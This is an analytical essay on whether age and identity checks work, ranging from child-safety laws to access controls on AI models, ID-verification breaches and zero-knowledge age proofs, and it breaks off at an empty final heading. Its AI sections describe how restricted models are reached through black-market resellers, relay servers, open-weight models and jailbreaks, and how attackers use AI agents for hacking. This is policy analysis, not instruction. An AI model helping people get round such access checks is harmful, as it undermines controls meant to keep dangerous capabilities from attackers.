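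The law aims to keep harmful material from children on social media, not to keep children off it. The share of 11- to 17-year-olds who recalled seeing such material in the previous four weeks was 70% before the duties took effect and 73% a few months after. Four of the services relied first on software that infers age from behaviour. Ofcom compared the number of users these services treated as children with its own estimates, and some of the services' figures were consistently lower. Ofcom's estimates include people who weren't logged in, which may explain part of the gap. Unless that explains the whole gap, those services were treating many children as adults. The same comparison would be a sensible test of OpenAI's age-prediction model for ChatGPT.

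### How much VPN use rose

The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reported the regulator's finding that visits to popular pornography sites fell immediately from 25 July 2025, while use of software to get around the restrictions surged. Daily use of VPN apps more than doubled within weeks and had partly fallen back by November.

Children seem to have made up a fairly small part of the rise in VPN use. In a March 2026 survey, 25% of children aged 11 to 17 said they had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. Ofcom warns that children may not admit to this. Even if the true figure were 10%, most of the children who used VPNs would have done so for other reasons, and adults who disliked the checks would probably account for much of the rise.

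VPN use is a poor measure of whether a child-protection law has failed, though critics often cite it as one. A surge in VPN use among adults shows that the law burdens them, but it is little evidence of what 12-year-olds are doing. If 12-year-olds aren't also turning to VPNs, the law is still serving its main purpose. The evidence is weaker for 16- and 17-year-olds, who are old enough to install a VPN themselves and have more reason to.

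### American pornography laws

The American state laws came earlier and, unlike the British law, can be compared with similar places that didn't adopt the rule. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, David Lang, Benjamin Listyg and colleagues made this comparison using Google search data. For each state with a law, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without a law whose earlier searches had followed the same path. Any gap that opened between the state and its synthetic control after the law could then be attributed to the law. They registered their methods in advance and ran the analysis many different ways so that the result wouldn't depend on any one choice of method.

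Searches for the largest site that complied with the laws fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. These percentages can't be added up to count people, because the sites started from different search levels.

The study measured searches rather than visits, and search data don't reveal anyone's age, so it can't show whether teenagers were more or less likely than adults to move to other sites. Pornhub, the largest complying site, also withdrew from several states instead of checking ages there, so part of the fall in searches reflects a site blocking all users rather than the effect of age checks.

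According to Ofcom, two 2026 studies of site visits, *Are you 18?* by Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues and *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* by Brown, Davis and Pope, found that Americans shifted from sites with checks to sites without them. The same pattern appears in both search and visit data, and in two countries, so it is probably real.

### South Korea and China

South Korea tried a broader rule. From 2007, its largest websites had to confirm users' identities before letting them post, in the hope that people would post less abuse if the authorities could trace them. Google refused to apply the rule to YouTube and in 2009 turned off uploads and comments for users whose country setting was South Korea, though anyone could change that setting. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. The judges saw no meaningful fall in illegal posts, and noted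 that users had moved to foreign sites, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage. By then, hackers had also stolen the personal details of millions of users from one Korean company.

Korea's night-time gaming ban, which began in 2011, was narrower. It barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. and relied on the same national identity numbers. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used annual surveys of Korean teenagers and concluded that the ban made practically no difference to how much the targeted teenagers used the internet. One reason is that the ban largely exempted mobile games just as teenagers were moving to them. The government decided in 2021 to abolish it.

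China has gone furthest. In 2019 it limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days, and in 2021 it cut this to one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players must register with their real identities.

The largest study of these limits, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), covers the 2019 rule. It compared how often accounts played heavily before and after the rule took effect, using more than seven billion hours of play recorded by Unity, whose software runs inside many games. Heavy play didn't fall. An account was 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week after the rule, an increase the researchers had decided in advance was too small to matter.

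The study's title is cautiously worded because the data were limited. Unity didn't record players' ages, so the much larger number of adults could have hidden a real fall among minors. The data also covered only games made with one company's tools, and ended before the much stricter limits of 2021.

Company figures for the later rule give the opposite impression. Tencent, China's biggest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. But Tencent can count players as minors only if their accounts are registered to minors, so a 13-year-old's hours on an adult's account count as adult hours. Some of the fall must be genuine, given its size and Tencent's use of face checks on some players, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

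### Who stopped, who moved, and which rules held

| Rule | Change in use | Where people went | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's account ban | Users aged 10 to 15 fell from 85.9% to 81.5%, account holders from 52.4% to 42.1% | Logged-out viewing, messaging and a few other apps | No comparison group |
| British checks on pornography | Visitors down by about a third | Some unchecked sites, and VPNs | Children and adults counted together |
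| British checks on dating apps | About 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds before and after | No sign that they left | Small samples |
| American state laws | Searches for the largest complying site down 51% | Non-complying sites and VPNs | Searches, not visits, and no ages |
| South Korea's night-time ban | Practically none | Mobile games were outside the ban | Self-reported survey answers |
| China's 2019 gaming limit | No fall in heavy play | Unknown | No ages, and one company's games |

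The people who stopped visiting were mostly those who didn't care very much. A child who lands on a pornography site by accident or out of mild curiosity closes the page when asked for a face scan. That is a benefit, because young children who find such sites by accident are among the people the law is most meant to protect. Many adults who dislike being checked also stopped visiting.

People who switched services usually went to the closest substitute they could easily find. Pornography has thousands of near-identical sites, so people could find another with a search engine. Social media has fewer substitutes because teenagers want to be where their friends are. That should have made Australia's ban easier to enforce, but it also gave children a strong reason to keep their accounts, and most platforms did little to stop them. Some of the difference between the countries may therefore reflect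 how hard platforms tried to enforce the rules, and the Australian figures could change considerably if the regulator wins a large penalty.

The checks that worked were required of everyone before access. British children spent less time on pornography sites that showed a blank page until the visitor passed a check than on sites that showed clothed images first. Platforms that checked users only after suspicious behaviour left children on the service for weeks or months. On the dating apps, a higher pass mark backed by a second check also helped.

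Enforcement explains much of the rest. Ofcom has opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since added checks or blocked British users. It has fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million. Cost was rarely the obstacle, since the typical check cost the companies Ofcom examined about six pence. But sites that lost visitors also lost advertising money, and a site that ignores the law can gain the visitors who leave. Ofcom has to act against small sites faster than people discover them, and it hasn't yet managed that with perhaps 20,000 sites, many run from abroad.

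## Whether such checks could hold for AI

When Britain required age checks on pornography sites, some visitors moved to sites that had none. People who object to a check on an AI service can likewise switch to a service without one, or run an open-weight model themselves, which requires no website and no company that a regulator could fine. Whether a check keeps someone out therefore depends on how they reach the model and how much effort they will make to avoid the check.

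### Six ways to reach a model

The two kinds of check available are the age signal that California will require from January 2027 and the checks that AI companies run on their own account holders.

| Route | Does an age signal arrive? | Does an account check apply? | What covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed app | Yes, in California, from most phones and computers | Yes, if the app requires an account | The company's own evidence that the stated age is wrong |
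| Web browser | Only through an account already linked to the app | Only if the site requires an account | A stricter age check, on chatbots that obey Adam's Law |
| API | No | Yes, on the developer who pays, but not on the developer's users | The developer's own checks, and classifiers that read the messages |
| Coding or agent software | Sometimes for a stand-alone app, never for a plug-in | Yes, while it uses a company's model | Classifiers and trusted-access programmes, but nothing once it runs on an open-weight model |
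| A model on the user's own machine | No | No | The cost of the hardware |
| Resold or shared access | No, or it describes somebody else | Yes, on the reseller or lender | Detection of unusual use, and action against resellers |

California's signal works as intended only for installed apps, because legislators dropped the proposed duties on browsers and website operators (ID Tech Wire, *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty*, 2026). If a 14-year-old opens a chatbot in her browser and has never installed its app, the company receives no signal. Adam's Law then requires a stricter check, but she can just as easily open a foreign site that ignores the law.

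The exemption for open-source operating systems covers systems released under the GPL, MIT, BSD and Apache licences, and Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* concludes that it includes most versions of Linux. Few 14-year-olds run Linux on a laptop, so the exemption probably lets few children avoid the checks. It matters more for servers, most of which run Linux and many of which now host AI agents.

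AB 1856 excludes stores for plug-ins that run only inside another program, a limit that has had less attention. Many programmers use AI through a plug-in in their code editor, so the editor's developer may have to request an age bracket while the maker of the AI plug-in does not.

Even if every device sent a signal, restrictions on dangerous capabilities would still depend on account checks, which cover only the account holder.

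### Resold access

Selling access to American models is an established trade in China, where their makers don't offer them. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to models including Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward their customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. The building has about 30 tenants in total, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

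*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning and later counted more than 80,000. A relay pools several accounts and passes along users' requests, so the AI company sees the relay but not the people using it. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, so no single hosting company could shut them all down.

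Identity checks would make reselling access to AI models more expensive, as they would the fake-account campaigns. But a reseller can serve many customers through one verified account, and the AI company would learn nothing about them from the check. The company would have to notice that the account was being used in ways no individual would use it.

Buyers also risk getting a different model from the one they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services used in 187 academic papers, mostly by researchers in places such as China where the official services are restricted. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model endpoints from three services, and 11 failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised. On a set of medical questions, a Google model scored about 84% through the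 official service but about 37% through the unofficial ones. A criminal who pays for a restricted model this way may well receive a weaker one, which makes resold access a poor substitute for a verified account, though it may be good enough for many purposes.

### Five people a check might have to stop

The child in the earlier examples could get past the birth date her mother entered by using a browser, borrowing an older person's phone or finding a chatbot that doesn't check ages. The Australian and British results suggest that most children do whatever is easy.

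Most 14-year-olds could not run a model at home on their own, but an app could do it for them. If the app came from a covered store, its developer would have to request the signal like any other developer.

An adult who is curious about what a restricted model can do, or who doesn't want to send a passport photo to an AI company, can easily avoid the check by legally downloading an open-weight model, which may also save him money. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long test run cost about $85 on two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Nobody designed the check to stop him, but once he switches, the company can no longer see what he asks.

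The evidence that people could evade such checks is strongest for small criminals. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the NCSC attributed the attackers' speed and low costs to software made for security testing, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers can get models from either source without proving their identity.

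*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that, according to the agency, the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Small criminals can do well with older models because many of their targets still have old flaws. CyberScoop also quotes an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina, in which an AI agent given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

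The NCSC did not publish how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. The proportion matters because stricter account checks would hinder resellers but not affect the use of open models.

An organised group can rent machines powerful enough for the largest open models and pay people with genuine documents to open accounts, much as the distillation campaigns used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Money is a small obstacle. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Identity checks deprive such a group of the newest capabilities and some reliability. They also leave a trail, which probably worries a ransomware gang more than it worries a company in a country that won't extradite its staff.

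Identity checks would probably hinder states the least. A state can issue genuine passports to its own agents and register real companies. China also has its own AI laboratories, but states have still used American commercial models. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Anthropic could describe that operation because it could see how its customers used its models, whereas an identity check on the account might have found nothing suspicious.

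More careful states may not appear in such accounts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. The same data suggest that AI lets low-skilled attackers work at the level of much more skilled ones. An ID check is also most likely to stop low-skilled attackers, as long as they have no other model to use.

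### How far open-weight models trail

An identity check on a closed model keeps a capability from an anonymous attacker only until an open-weight model has the same capability. Several groups have estimated how long that takes.

In mid-2026, AISI tested open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from the previous November on the networks. This lag of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

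In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* cites Lyptus Research's figure of 5.7 months. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, probably because developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to public tests. The choice of test also matters for hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both on a test of building working exploits. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's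 testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

The lag also varies with the kind of progress. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate doesn't predict how quickly open models will repeat them. A lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the leading models of January or February, before those jumps. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If the usual lag holds, an open model will do the same by about the middle of 2027, but it may take longer.

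Suppose that on 1 June a company releases a model with a new hacking ability and requires ID from anyone who uses it. With open models 4 to 7 months behind, an anonymous attacker can get a similar ability from one between October and January. Resold accounts and jailbreaks could give it to him sooner. The check therefore delays him by at most about 4 to 7 months, though each new model starts a new delay. As long as closed models keep improving and open models don't catch up, vetted users stay several months ahead of everyone else.

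The largest open models still need powerful hardware. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 is built on a model with 700 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, that model would take up 350 gigabytes, more than ten times the memory of a top home graphics card. Most people who run it privately will have to rent computers, so a cloud provider could check their identity. That check would work only briefly. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

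Restricting open models as well would lengthen the delay, but the leading ones are Chinese, and American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. AISI stresses that publication is permanent, because people can download copies and remove the safeguards. The June order against Anthropic may have helped Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 one day later, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

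Developers may be more willing to delay releasing their models. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was limiting access to GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments. By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked it as the top open-weight model. Z.ai apparently saw some value in giving defenders access first, even though it gives its models away.

### What defenders can do with the delay

AISI calls a delay of a few months preparation time, while critics of access controls often treat it as a failure. Suppose a vetted researcher uses a closed model to find a flaw in hospital software in June, and the maker issues a fix in July. A hospital that installs the fix in August is already protected when an open model can find the same flaw in October. The delay doesn't help a hospital that updates its systems only once a year.

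Some defenders have used the time. The NCSC told organisations in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* to prepare for large numbers of fixes, and software makers issued them at record rates over the summer. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November the NCSC reported an increase, but those attacks used old weaknesses, so they don't refute the argument for delay. They do show that many organisations hadn't installed fixes they already had, and a longer delay might not change that.

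Two other points weaken the argument. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A company can't let an agent experiment on the systems it depends on, while an attacker doesn't care what he breaks. Epoch AI's work on Firefox also shows that a fix can help attackers. After the developers published the corrected code, but before users received the update, GLM-5.3 worked out from the correction how to attack the old version. Once a fix is public, what matters is how quickly users install it, which identity checks don't affect.

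Delay is therefore most useful between the discovery of a flaw and the release of its fix. Trusted-access programmes suit that period well because they let defenders look for flaws with a stronger model than most attackers have.

### A leaky check on features and a leaky check on capabilities

If a chatbot has 1,000 users aged 14 and an age signal correctly identifies 600 of them, those 600 get time limits and no simulated romance, while the other 400 get the same chatbot they would have had without the check. The harm probably falls by less than 60%, because the teenagers most attached to the chatbot are the most likely to evade the check. But each child who gets the restricted version benefits regardless of what the others do.

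If 100 attackers want a dangerous capability and a vetting process has a 95% chance of stopping each one, five get through on average. If their chances are independent, the probability of stopping all 100 is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6%. For even a 50% chance of stopping everybody, the process would have to stop each attacker about 99.3% of the time, which few checks on strangers' documents are likely to do.

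How much this matters depends on the harm. If each attacker steals from different victims, the damage adds up much as it does with the children, and stopping 95 out of 100 attackers prevents most of it. If one attacker could shut down a country's hospitals, or publish an exploit that everybody else copies, the five who get through might do nearly as much damage as all 100. Most of the attacks in the NCSC's report resemble the first kind, but governments usually justify restricting models by citing the second, which checks are least reliable at preventing.

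Open models widen the difference between checks on children and checks on attackers. A 14-year-old who is given a restricted chatbot will often use it, because it does most of what she wants. An attacker who is refused still wants the dangerous help, so he has every reason to look for it elsewhere, including in open models, and even a perfect check on closed models would only delay him.

The case for checking who can access AI capabilities is stronger when the lag is long, the defenders are quick and the attacker is unskilled. It is always weak when the attacker is a state. Age checks can do some good for children even if they often fail, provided that companies apply them and the restricted version is good enough that children keep using it.

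### What would settle it

The useful figure for minors is the share of their total chatbot time spent on restricted versions, where the total includes services they switch to. Company reports alone can't supply this figure, because a company can't see what teenagers do on its rivals' websites. Researchers would need to follow the same teenagers before and after the rules take effect, in California and in a state without such a law. eSafety followed children this way in Australia, but without a comparison group.

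California's timetable allows an even better test. In the first half of 2027, before most duties towards minors begin, a company could turn on the children's settings for a random half of the minors it identifies, then compare the two groups' hours of use, crisis messages and the number who leave. Any company that plans to be ready by July could do this at little extra cost, though it might be reluctant to publish the results.

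A company that vets users for access to dangerous capabilities could measure how well its vetting works by having testers apply under false pretences and counting how many get in. OpenAI and Anthropic have published no such figure. Such a figure would replace the guessed 5% in the example above, but it wouldn't show whether rejected attackers used something else.

To learn that, investigators would have to record, for each serious attack, which model the attacker used and how they got it. This is often impossible now. *AI Security 2026* (Sophos, 2026) explains that an attacker's use of AI usually leaves no visible trace. Sophos, a security firm, could prove it in one case, but only because the attacker's software was still on a device the firm could examine. AI companies have logs of how their own models are used, and some victims have the attackers' tools, but nobody can combine the two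 unless both groups share what they have.

If the traced attacks mostly used open models, tighter ID checks on closed models would have stopped few of them. If resellers supplied most of the models, it would be worth strengthening account checks and acting against the resellers. If attackers mainly used verified accounts in their own names, the companies would need to monitor what customers do more closely than they check who they are.

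## What the checks cost in privacy, and what cryptography can change

A company that checks who its customers are and monitors what they do has two sets of records about them. How much privacy a customer loses depends on what the check collects, who keeps it and for how long. A chatbot company can confirm that a user is an adult and keep almost no data, or it can leave a copy of her passport on a contractor's server for years.

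### Three ways to show that somebody is 40

Take a 40-year-old who wants the adult version of a chatbot.

In California, from January 2027, she can type her birth date into a new phone. Apple or Google keeps the date with her account, presumably for as long as the account exists, and the chatbot's developer receives only the bracket "18 and over". Anyone who stole the developer's records would learn that she is an adult. The design reveals a little more about minors, because an app that requested the signal every day would see a girl's bracket change on her sixteenth birthday, and its developer would then know her exact birth date.

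If the company asks for ID instead, she photographs her passport and her face for a contractor such as Persona, which runs checks for OpenAI and Anthropic. The contractor then holds her name, birth date, passport number and pictures of her face. How long it keeps them is hard to find out, and she has no way to confirm the published figures. In *the watchers, pt. 2*, the security researcher vmfunc (2026) published emails from Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, saying that each customer company sets its own retention period, up to a limit, and that Persona erases most data as soon as the check is complete. TheBlaze reported that Song put the limit at three years. According to vmfunc, OpenAI publicly allows up to a year.

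With a digital credential, an issuer such as a government checks a person's age once and puts a signed record on their phone. A website can then check their age through the phone without receiving the record itself.

| Design | What the chatbot company learns | Who else holds data | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared age bracket | One of four age ranges | Apple or Google has the typed birth date | Presumably the life of the account |
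| ID upload to a contractor | That she passed, and often who she is | The contractor has images of her passport and face | From moments to years, depending on the company's settings |
| Digital credential | That she is old enough, and usually who issued the credential | The issuer has her birth date, which a government had already | The credential stays on her phone until it expires |

### Discord's appeals desk

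A service can accumulate ID photos even if most of its users never send one, as happened at the chat platform Discord. Discord said in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that an intruder seeking a ransom had compromised 5CA, a customer service contractor, and that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government ID exposed. Dissent (2025), in *Discord Confirms 70,000 Government IDs Exposed in Third-Party Breach*, dates the incident to 20 September 2025 and reports that the attackers claimed more than 2.1 million ID photos, a figure Discord disputes.

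The contractor had the photos because it reviewed age appeals. Any service that estimates ages will wrongly stop some adults, as in the earlier worked example. If the service asks them for ID, the documents end up with whoever handles appeals, who may have much weaker security than the firm that built the age check.

### Persona's exposed code

On 16 February 2026, vmfunc and two other researchers reported that a Persona test site was serving readable source code for the firm's web interface, 2,456 files in all. *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), by Persona's director of security, gives the company's account. An engineer had set up the site twelve days earlier and allowed source maps, files that turn the compressed code a browser downloads back into readable code. Persona had no clear policy against source maps on test sites and no automatic alarm for them. The firm took the site down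 24 minutes after its security team learned of the problem. Harris says that the site held no customer data and that any visitor's browser already downloads the same code in compressed form.

Nobody's passport leaked, so this was a much smaller failure than Discord's. It attracted attention because the code revealed what a verification firm can do with a submitted photo. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that researchers counted 269 distinct checks, including searches for news coverage linking a person to terrorism or espionage, and facial comparison against watchlists. Song replied that these are options, and that a social-media company checking ages wouldn't need the ones an employer uses for background checks.

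The researchers also found a dedicated Persona service for OpenAI that had been running since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI told users about any identity checks. Song wrote that it compares a name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, stores nothing and contains no facial recognition. He also wrote that Persona passes none of OpenAI's data to the American or Canadian financial-intelligence agencies. vmfunc thought the explanation plausible but couldn't verify it from outside.

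Song wrote that Persona offers facial comparison to other customers because it can clear innocent people faster. More than 99% of matches against sanctions lists and lists of politically prominent people are false, he wrote, because so many people share a name, a birth date or a country. In both Persona's case and Discord's, a check that began with little data produced mistakes, and the company collected more sensitive data to correct them.

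Discord was ending a trial of Persona at about the same time. Discord said its vendors deleted ID documents quickly, in most cases immediately after confirming an age. But Gioino found an archived help page on which Discord told some British users that Persona could keep their information for up to seven days.

### 153 million driving-licence scans

The largest known leak came from checks that people passed in person. *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (Krebs, 2026) reported on 1 September that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. Its operators had offered Krebs's own licence as a free sample. The scan's timestamp matched a day in June 2025 when he had rented a car from Hertz. His mother's licence, which she had handed to the rental agent at the same time, was also for sale, with a timestamp a few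 seconds from his. Other people's scans led him to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for businesses such as car-rental firms and cannabis dispensaries.

IDScan acknowledged in its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) that an intruder had access to part of its cloud system from 4 April to 2 September 2026. It said the intrusion was limited to its VeriScan product and that the data could include names, birth dates, contact details and ID numbers. It hasn't explained how the intruder got in. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, sees a possible clue in the company's statement that it restricted or shut down some of its APIs afterwards.

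IDScan estimated in a filing with the Illinois attorney general that 13 to 15 million people were affected, which is also far from the sellers' count of licences. Both numbers could be roughly right if the sellers were counting scans, because IDScan handles more than 22 million scans a month and many people show their licence repeatedly. But 15 million is only about one adult in twenty in the United States and Canada, and Krebs found the licences of nine people after asking a little over a dozen friends and relatives. They weren't a random sample, since they included frequent travellers, but the result suggests that the company's estimate is low. IDScan told the authorities that it was still investigating and hadn't seen the whole stolen collection because full access required payment.

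The leak was so large because IDScan kept the scans. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, found in IDScan's documentation that the company retained every record by default and that customers on its cheapest plan couldn't change this. If IDScan's dates are right, its system still held the June 2025 scan at least nine months after Hertz last needed to check it.

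Stolen scans also make other companies' checks less reliable. Those for sale included infrared and ultraviolet images of the security features that scanners look for, and experts warned Krebs that criminals could use them to forge licences that pass the scanners. An AI company that also asks for a live selfie has some protection against this, but one that checks only the document has little.

None of these scans came from a chatbot company or an online age check. Still, on 23 November six members of Congress wrote to five identity-verification firms, including Persona, about the breach. Craig Keefner, an analyst who tracks companies that sell ID scanners, reviewed 26 of them and found that ten publish nothing about how long they keep ID images. He told Krebs that legislators have focused on requiring checks and have done little to require deletion. Illinois, for example, makes cannabis dispensaries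 scan every customer's ID but sets no time limit for keeping the image. New York's chatbot law is an exception because it requires immediate deletion.

### An ID beside a conversation

A thief can use a stolen licence scan for fraud, but the scan doesn't reveal what its owner thinks or fears. A stolen chatbot conversation may be extremely intimate, but the thief won't know whose it is unless the user identified herself in it. Someone who has both the conversation and the user's licence scan can learn, for example, that a particular woman at a particular address asked how to leave her husband.

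Verified names also make conversations searchable by person. A blackmailer with ten million anonymous chats would have to read through them for details that identify someone. With a name on each account, he could look up a particular politician or his ex-wife. An employer or a prosecutor with lawful access could do the same. A user who showed a passport to open an account would also find it harder to deny that the account was hers.

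The members of Congress raised a related worry in their letter, writing that foreign adversaries can increasingly "infer Americans' behavior through commercial data linked to government credentials" (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). The Discord intruder got a small version of this kind of combined record, since the contractor's files contained usernames, internet addresses and messages to support staff as well as IDs.

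Keeping the ID with a contractor and the conversations with the AI company helps, because a thief then has to break into both. It helps less if an account number links the two sets of records, or if the AI company copies the verified name into its own. Deleting the passport photo then leaves the most damaging information in place, which is the link between a person's name and their conversations. A paying subscriber loses less privacy, because the company usually has her name from her card already. Someone using a free version under a throwaway email address may lose all of her anonymity.

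How much loss of privacy is justified depends on why the company is checking. An operator that only needs to know whether a user is an adult has no use for her name, but a programme such as OpenAI's Daybreak needs names because it aims partly to deter misuse.

### How a phone can prove an age and nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator learn that a user is an adult without learning anything else about her. A simpler proof illustrates the basic idea. In it, a phone proves that it holds a secret number x without revealing x. The numbers g and y are public, and y = g^x. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large number, so nobody can work back from y to x.

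The phone picks a random number r and sends t = g^r. The website replies with a random number c. The phone sends z = r + c·x, and the site checks whether g^z = t·y^c. A phone that has x passes because g^(r + c·x) = g^r·(g^x)^c. The site never sees r, so it learns nothing about x from z. A phone without x could guess c in advance and prepare an answer that passes for that one value, but the site chooses c afterwards from an enormous range.

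An age proof uses random masking and unpredictable questions in a similar way, to check a longer calculation. It works as follows.

1. The issuer confirms the user's birth date, b. Her phone creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in a secure chip. The issuer signs a record containing b and the public key, K, and sends the phone its signature, s.
2. The website asks for proof that the user is at least 18 and sends a random number that it will never use again.
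3. The phone signs that number with its private key. It then produces a proof that it knows values b, K and s such that s is the issuer's valid signature on b and K, b is at least 18 years before today, and the private key belonging to K signed the website's number. The proof contains none of these values.
4. The website checks the proof against the issuer's published key. It learns one bit, yes or no, and normally which issuer signed.

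The random number in step 2 prevents replay. Somebody who recorded the exchange and sent it to the site again would fail, because the site would be using a new number. The private key ties the credential to one device, so a boy who copied his sister's credential file to his phone couldn't produce the signature in step 3.

The proofs are also unlinkable, meaning that nobody can use them to match two of a user's visits. The phone uses fresh random values each time, so two proofs share nothing that could link them. Even if the issuer and the website pooled their records, they couldn't tell which of the adults with credentials had visited.

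Many digital IDs use an older and simpler method. The issuer signs each fact about a person in a hidden form, and her phone reveals only that she is over 18, along with the issuer's signature. This hides her name, but if the phone shows the same signature every time, websites can use it to link her visits. The usual remedy, which the European Union's app uses, is to issue credentials in batches and use each one once. Websites then can't link her visits, but the issuer could if it had recorded which credentials it gave her and the websites cooperated.

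A website that could choose any cut-off date could also work out a visitor's exact birth date from yes-or-no answers, since each question could halve the possible dates and about 16 questions would be enough. A wallet therefore has to restrict which ages a site may ask about and how often. The proof also doesn't hide the visitor's internet address or keep her anonymous once she logs in under her own name.

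### Bans and limits need some linkability

Unlinkability makes it hard for a company to ban somebody or limit how many accounts one person opens. If no two proofs have anything in common, a user whom the company bans on Monday can return on Tuesday as a stranger. A common remedy is to include a secret random number in the credential and have the phone compute a tag from it:

N = H(secret, service, period)

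Here H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs and which nobody can feasibly reverse. "Service" is the website's name and "period" is a stretch of time, such as March 2027. The phone sends N with its proof, which now also shows that the phone computed N correctly from the secret in a signed credential.

A person keeps the same tag at a given website throughout March, so the site can refuse her a second account or block her tag. Another website gets a different tag for her, so the two sites can't link her by comparing tags. On 1 April she gets a new tag at every site.

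This power reduces users' privacy, because the site can link all of one person's visits in March. Two visits by the same person can be linked if and only if they are to the same service in the same period. A site that uses a one-day period can follow a visitor for only a day, but anyone it bans can return the next day. If the period never ends, the site can ban someone permanently, but it can also link all of that person's visits.

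A site can limit visits with less loss of privacy if it doesn't also need to ban users. The phone can add a counter, so that the tag becomes H(secret, service, period, i), and prove that i is between 1 and 5. She can then make five visits in March with five unrelated tags. A sixth visit would have to repeat an earlier tag, so the site would refuse it. But the site couldn't ban her by blocking one of those tags, because she would still have the other four.

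For a chatbot with accounts, the simple tag takes away little privacy, because the login already links a user's visits. OpenAI could use the tag to enforce its limit of one verified account per person without learning anyone's name, though it would then have no name to give the police. Personhood credentials rely on a similar mechanism.

The secret has to be random. If a phone computed the tag from a driving-licence number, anyone with the stolen IDScan records could calculate the tag for each number and find out who had used a service. Lost phones are also a problem, because an issuer that gives the owner a new secret lets her escape every ban, while one that keeps a copy of the old secret can calculate her tags and identify her.

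### Where people can use them

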